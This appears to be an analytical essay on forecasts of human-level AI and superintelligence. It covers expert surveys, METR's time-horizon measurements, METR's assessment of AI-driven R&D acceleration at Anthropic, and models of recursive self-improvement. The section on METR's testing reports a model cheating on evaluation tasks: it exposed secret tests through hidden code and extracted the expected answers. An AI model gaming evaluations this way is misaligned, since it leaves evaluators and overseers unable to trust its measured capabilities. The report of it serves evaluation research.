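The 2023 survey's date of 2047 is an aggregate and need not match any respondent's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to get a probability for every year. They then averaged these probabilities across respondents for each year. The resulting curve crosses 50% in 2047.

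The mean of the years themselves would be useless because some respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for the number of years until full automation of labour becomes 50% likely is about 784,000.

Averaging probabilities avoids this, but it gives a lot of influence to confident minorities. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 2%, 10% and 90%. Their mean is 34% and their median is 10%. Adamczewski found the same pattern across the survey. For early years, a minority who expect HLMI soon pull the mean well above the median, and for later years a minority of sceptics hold it down. Using the median therefore makes early arrival look less likely. That is appropriate if the confident minority are overconfident, but not if they know something the others don't, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

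He also considered the geometric mean of odds, a method that some forecasting specialists recommend and that gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person's estimate is 10% and another's falls from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The method fails here because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% can make the whole result zero.

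Adamczewski's preferred analysis treats tasks and occupations as two versions of one question, weights them equally, and uses the median respondent. Applied to the data that produced 2047, it gives 2073. Most of the 26-year difference comes from including the occupation answers, since his methods and the original ones give very similar middle dates when applied to each question separately. The 20% point also moves, from 2031 for tasks alone to 2048 for the pooled answers. This matters more for planning research than the change in the middle date, because unfinished work would do the most harm in the early years. Adamczewski has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that using the median respondent is better than using the mean. The shape of the fitted curve makes almost no difference.

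He advises against quoting the median year alone. In his summary, experts think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Even this summary leaves out how much the respondents disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%.

Writers who cite the survey for a date usually give only the earlier of its two answers. Adamczewski checked 20 academic works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for human-level machines. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and none gave only the later date for occupations. This is partly why the survey is known for predicting the 2040s.

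### How earlier forecasts have turned out

A forecast for 2042 can't be scored yet, but the same kinds of people have made shorter-range forecasts that can. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

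Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about eighteen months of forecasts with what happened, including his own as a member of the institute's panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average, and AI scored 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

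Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. He attributes his own mistakes partly to being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He had forecast a rate of progress between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

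Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, 28 years earlier. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and Todd thinks this could take years. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%. The experts on the institute's panel were divided in 2025. A quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

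This is decent evidence that the medians for HLMI are too late, but it is weaker than the list of misses suggests. Most of the misses concern benchmarks, which favour the well-specified problems at which AI has improved fastest. HLMI requires machines to do everything, including physical work. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none have appeared. Many of the errors also share a cause, so five misses aren't five independent failures. Someone who underestimated the trend in 2025 would have predicted slower progress than occurred in both mathematics and programming.

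Researchers have not always erred in the same direction. When AI Impacts repeated 18 questions about specific tasks from its 2016 survey, the later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. In 2022, an observer might have concluded that researchers tend to be too optimistic about particular tasks. Given the recent record, it would be reasonable to move the survey dates for HLMI earlier, perhaps by several years, but the record doesn't establish how many. Grace recommends treating the survey forecasts as rough estimates and following them with more dedicated analysis.

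All the medians in the table also predate the evidence that alarmed many forecasters in November 2026. On 5 November METR reported that AI was developing at Anthropic roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. The AI Impacts median of 2042 reflects what published researchers believed at the end of 2024, almost two years earlier, and the institute's answers were about six months old. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report into account in the forecast they published on 10 November, but they are a small group who already expected fast progress. Most respondents to a new survey would have to decide how far to trust a conclusion they couldn't check, because Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

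## The case for superintelligence within a few years

Most people who expect superintelligence within a few years base their forecast on the automation of AI research. AI systems complete longer and longer programming tasks, so they may soon do all the programming at an AI company. If they also learn to judge which experiments are worth running, they can take over the research. Recursive self-improvement could then lead to superintelligence, perhaps within months. There is good evidence that AI is taking over much of the programming and some evidence that it is already speeding up research, but very little evidence about what would happen after that.

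### Longer and longer tasks

The best-known evidence is METR's measure of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate is 50%. A four-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though the model may need only minutes for them.

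The tasks must vary widely in difficulty, because no ordinary benchmark is both easy enough for a model from 2019 and hard enough for a recent one. METR combined three sets of tasks in its original study, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The easiest are 66 single steps in a programmer's work that each take a person one to thirty seconds. The hardest include research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

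The horizon has grown exponentially, so anyone who wants a date can extend the line. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 8.7 more doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, close to the recent pace, AI would complete half of all year-long tasks by autumn 2028. If it doubles every seven months, METR's older estimate, that would take until the end of 2030. Opus 4.5's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, and even at the faster pace that horizon wouldn't reach a working year until late 2029.

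*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's early 2026 figures, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but its author expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. AI companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget, companies can't keep expanding it faster than the budget grows. Even so, the author's median forecast for AGI is three years away.

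METR has also had trouble measuring the newest models. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited bugs or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Counting these runs as successes overstates the model's time horizon, but counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

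METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR's way of timing people explains some of the gap, since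 an expert in a particular area can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or twenty months at the recent pace. If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, the gap would push the forecasts back by less than two years. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to AI, but if the difference persists, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI will automate research.

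### From programming to research judgement

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, has some of the most detailed public figures on automation inside an AI company. They cover coding agents, which are AI systems that do programming work over many steps with little supervision. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

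Researchers at OpenAI find the agents useful. In October each researcher ran them for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Of 28 researchers OpenAI asked, 27 preferred its newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer assisted by a model from 2024. Their preference doesn't show how much faster the research goes, because an agent can produce a lot of code for experiments that aren't worth running.

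Choosing those experiments takes what AI researchers call research taste. A large experiment can use a substantial part of a company's computing power, so someone who usually picks the right one makes more progress with the same machines. Taste is hard to train by reinforcement learning because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good, whereas a computer can check within minutes whether a program passes its tests.

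METR's November tests included work of this kind. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small tests of a broad ability, but they are closer to the work of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) than another programming benchmark would be.

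The people who built OpenAI's recent models mostly agree. They credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on the first and largest stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher told the company he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

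OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents were by then contributing to every stage of the research but still rarely did high-level planning. Progress from intern to researcher therefore depends heavily on high-level planning, the skill for which there is least evidence.

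### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model simulates how these abilities might develop together. In the model, AI capabilities depend on computing power and better algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. The forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for AI to do all of a company's programming. They have to choose that length themselves, because nobody knows what horizon on METR's tasks corresponds to automating real programming.

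The forecasters rate the research taste of AI systems against the range of human researchers and assume that it improves as capabilities grow. In their simulation, as AI writes more of the code and chooses better experiments, algorithms improve faster and the next milestone comes sooner. They run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and use the share of runs that reach a milestone by a given date as the probability of reaching it by then.

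What happens after an SAR depends on how fast research gets harder. Each improvement leaves fewer easy ideas to find, but it also provides better AI to look for the rest. In a simplified version, suppose that one doubling in AI's efficiency takes T months and that each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q) months.

If the first doubling takes 6 months (T = 6) and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before (q = 0.8), ten doublings take about 27 months, compared with 60 at a constant pace. If q is 1.2, they take about 13 years. Forecasters call the first case a software-only singularity, in which better software keeps progress accelerating without more hardware. Nobody has been able to measure q for fully automated research, so two forecasters can agree on the date of an SAR and still disagree by years about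 when superintelligence will arrive.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. The model released in December 2025 put superintelligence at about 2034. Its dates were later mostly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all of the programming. In April 2026 they estimated that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, and moved their dates earlier. By August Kokotajlo gave an SAR even odds of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

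These dates refer to different events (AGI, superintelligence and an SAR), so they don't form a single series. But the December 2025 delay was due to an assumption about how much AI assists researchers today, and METR was able to investigate that assumption at Anthropic a few months later.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside examination of whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it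 free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed about the evidence, but most of those who worked on the project came to accept the doubling.

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years' progress in one. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic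 using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change of pace.

The confidence interval understates how uncertain the factor is. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its choices in the analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make comparisons with them misleading.

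OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. The two periods overlap, so the comparison probably misses some of the acceleration, but the small difference is a reason not to assume that every leading company has doubled its pace.

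METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply started to increase its training compute faster, and it thought other causes had contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can also spend more on staff, data or experiments.

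Anthropic's employees gave the highest estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the estimate they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

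METR found no major obstacle to further improvement in capabilities over the next twelve months, in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it got more information. It also warned that progress on well-specified tasks might not carry over to messier ones. The benchmarks in the index mostly have answers that a computer or another model can check, and coding agents are best at that kind of work.

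Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and make the risks worse. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

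His defence is reasonable, but the public evidence is of very uneven quality. The benchmark scores are decent evidence of acceleration at Anthropic on tasks with checkable answers. The claim that AI caused most of that acceleration matters more for forecasts, but readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement on it. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

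### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company that makes progress twice as fast must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed. She wants to find the labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output.

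She treats capabilities as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic has sometimes called algorithmic improvements "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as buying more computers. When two quantities multiply, their exponential growth rates add. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and m the earlier growth rate of the multipliers, so that capabilities used to grow at c + m. Cotra assumes that training compute has kept growing at its old rate, in line with METR's finding, so the multipliers must account for the whole acceleration. If they now grow k times as fast as before,

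2(c + m) = c + km, so k = 2 + c/m.

If training compute used to grow half as fast as the multipliers, k is 2.5, and if the two grew equally fast, k is 3. Cotra also gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

The next step is from multipliers to labour. Researchers have to test their ideas, and that takes computing power as well as time. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, using a standard formula from economics called a Cobb-Douglas function:

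rate of finding multipliers ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If AI has not added to the compute available for experiments, making discoveries k times as fast takes k² times as much labour. A speedup of two to three times therefore implies a labour uplift of roughly four to nine times.

That would double the pace at the start. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and hiring grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift may have reached about tenfold after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic's employees reported, but METR put little weight on the polls, so the match is not strong confirmation.

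Cotra compares an uplift of ten to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world. This would speed up research more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams lose time to coordination and waiting for one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a k between 2 and 3 would require an uplift of only about 3 to 5. With an exponent of 0.3, it would require 10 to 39. The result also depends on the starting figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4, METR's estimate with all developers included, and AI is responsible for 80% of it, then AI multiplies the pace by 1.32. In that case k is 1.64, assuming training compute and multipliers previously grew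 at the same rate, and the required uplift is only 2.7 before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra's method of converting one quantity to the other is sound, but plausible assumptions give a wide range of uplifts, of which ten is only one.

If AI continues to improve, it will speed up researchers further, and they will improve AI faster still. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating this process leads to superintelligence within a year. But each further gain would require a large increase in labour. By the same formula, if the earlier growth rates were equal, doubling the pace again, to four times the old rate, would require k to be 7 and the uplift to be 49, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. AI may well provide that much labour, since Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity gain had doubled in a few months. People who expect slower progress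 mainly object that there may not be enough computing power for the experiments.

Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress that is twice as fast as the highest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation plausibly caused. Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

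### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days after METR's assessment. They estimated that AI alone multiplies the pace of Anthropic's progress by about 1.7, assuming that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later. Less than three months before the new forecasts, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

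They then estimated when an SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
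| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Without a deliberate slowdown, the group expects an SAR in 2027 and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Such AI could automate all white-collar work but would still fall short of superintelligence. Davidson's model reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can keep accelerating without more hardware.

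The methods in the table share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Several use METR's estimate of the speed-up, and others use Anthropic's ratings of its own automation or its employees' self-reports. If Anthropic's progress turns out to be unusual, or if AI caused less of it than METR thinks, most of the dates will move later. However, several of the extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, and including it would move their dates earlier.

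The February 2027 date is the least secure. To get it, the forecasters kept only the simulations that produced a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, which were few and unusual. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date became later. If something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model is often wrong in some way, and in that case selecting the runs that match doesn't fix it. The forecasters looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

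Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the group's estimate, but he doesn't dispute METR's findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he writes that he changed his forecast only a little because he had already expected roughly this much acceleration. Others had more to revise, and he notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% this year. Mowshowitz also cites Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures and calculated that its model Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

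OpenAI's November figures and METR's tests of judgement came out after the group's forecast, and they make an SAR in 2027 look somewhat less likely. An SAR needs excellent research taste, and in November METR's researchers could not use any evaluation that a model had designed. AI would have to improve from that level to outperforming the best human researchers in about a year. This is possible, since agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, but most of those tasks had results that somebody could check.

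## The case for decades

People who expect superintelligence in 2045 or later mostly accept that AI is taking over programming at AI companies, but they doubt that superintelligence will quickly follow. They argue that programming is a small part of human work, and that the rest depends on experiments, factories and customers, which better code does little to speed up.

### Ten conditions for 2043

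Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give the most extreme estimate in their essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Sanders was working on AGI at OpenAI at the time. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They divide its arrival into ten steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

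| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
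| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten uncertain probabilities gives a small answer almost whatever the probabilities are. Their estimates have a geometric mean of 58%. A mean of 79% would give an answer of 10%, and a mean of 93% would give about 50%. Cautious people also tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%. Someone who writes 90% for ten steps that each deserve 99% ends up with 35% instead of 90%.

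They reply that they checked for two mistakes that would make the method unfair. The first is overlooking alternative routes, so they chose steps general enough to cover any algorithm. The second is judging each step in isolation, when success at earlier steps may make later ones more likely. They therefore assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than we do today. They also think war and regulation would be more likely in such a world, which lowers some of their estimates.

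This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the third step alone still divides the answer by six. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second and consider today's hardware about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶, and Erdil's figure of 10¹⁵ would remove the whole gap. Raising the third step's probability to 90% gives an answer of 2.2%. If AGI needs less computation, it also needs fewer chips, and raising the fifth step to 90% as well gives 4.4%. Taking the first two steps for granted too gives 18%.

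None of the ten steps is complete in November 2026, and nobody can score the last five until 2043. AI has made the most progress on the first two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that many skills take people years of practice, getting feedback on each attempt before the next. AI companies have partly got around this by giving models thousands of rounds of practice on problems with checkable answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. Skills without checkable answers are still much harder to train this way. METR's findings at Anthropic aren't evidence about robots or wars.

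The larger problem with using this estimate is that it concerns a different event. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that even "the unambiguous attainment of expensive superhuman AGI" wouldn't count. Superintelligence doesn't require robots, a price below $25 an hour or mass production. Leaving out those three steps raises their estimate to 9% (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.377), although they didn't choose the numbers for that purpose. They also accept that cost is irrelevant if the danger comes from a system that needs to do something catastrophic only once.

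### All the work that people do remotely

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median forecast of around 2045 for the full automation of remote work, with about a 30% chance of it within ten years. Superintelligence could come later, because it requires more than matching remote workers, or earlier, because a company could build it before anyone had deployed enough AI to replace them all.

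Erdil distrusts forecasts based on how impressive AI seems, and uses revenue to measure how much work AI does. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home. He scales this up to roughly $20 trillion for the world, his estimate of the revenue AI would earn by automating all remote work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

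He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and grew a tenth as fast after the dotcom crash. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.43 years and the third about two, so seven doublings take 26 years. He says the exact percentage doesn't matter much, because almost any lasting slowdown leads to a forecast of decades.

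The slowdown has not started. Erdil put the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. He also asks whether the company can keep growing so fast once it has no more market share to take from OpenAI. Erdil also observed that revenue per chip had been flat since ChatGPT came out, at about $10,000 a year for each H100, a leading Nvidia chip. That may still hold. If the industry earned $20 billion in early 2025, revenue has since grown about fivefold, and the supply of computing power probably grew by nearly as much.

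Erdil's other argument for 2045 is based on computing power. He expects AI to need, at first, at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. This follows from Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers easily beat people at tasks that evolution didn't prepare the brain for, such as arithmetic, but struggle with things people find natural. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at researching a report. He calculates that spending $10 trillion a year on data centres in 2045 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, about ten times the capacity of all human brains.

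At the present pace, AI's computing capacity would match that of all human brains much earlier, in spring 2031. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. By Erdil's figures, Nvidia's data-centre chips had about one two-thousandth of the capacity of all human brains at the end of 2024, a gap of 11 doublings. But the trend would probably break before then because of the expense. Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. Even if computation became ten times cheaper, buying 2,000 times as much would cost $20 trillion a year, as much as all the wages it was meant to replace.

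Erdil's threshold is probably too high, because he compares AI with all human brains when only a minority of people work remotely. If one person in ten does, AI would need a tenth of the computing power and would reach the threshold in 2029, at a cost of about $2 trillion a year. His argument supports dates from about 2030 to 2045, depending on whose brains he counts and how long spending can grow.

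The evidence from November 2026 weighs most against Erdil's view of research. He did not expect algorithmic progress to speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, which contradicts his view if the estimate is right. A doubling is still far short of the tenfold acceleration that he gave about a 10% chance of happening within a decade without much more hardware. He called his own arguments against such an acceleration "not very strong".

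### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing a method from turning it into a product and getting people to use it. A model can pass a medical exam the day it is released, but a hospital still has to test it on patients, change its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factory owners took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories around electric motors.

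So far the economy looks much as they would expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Such averages may be a poor guide to what follows. Smith argues that once a technology is good enough to be worth adopting, productivity rises quickly in the places that adopt it, citing studies of electrification and computerised machines.

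METR's assessment covers only one AI company, so it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption outside AI companies. But AI companies can adopt their own products almost immediately. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay superintelligence only if AI companies need something from their customers first.

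AI companies need money for chips, and their systems may also need experience of real work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but stays much worse at messier work where training data are scarce. An AI company might then have a superhuman programmer for years without superintelligence.

### Whether AI can keep accelerating itself

Most forecasts of superintelligence within a few years need AI to improve itself faster and faster. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors calculated in 2026 whether AI could keep accelerating without additional researchers or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

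strength of the loop = return to research × gain in capability from better algorithms × gain in research effort from more capable AI.

If the value is above 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one and progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally smaller one, and progress slows unless companies keep adding people and computers.

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that it rises by 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1.

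Their best evidence on the actual gain is a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. Recent Claude models scored 16 points higher than the one Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the strength of the loop at 0.56. They think the staff probably exaggerated the gain, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

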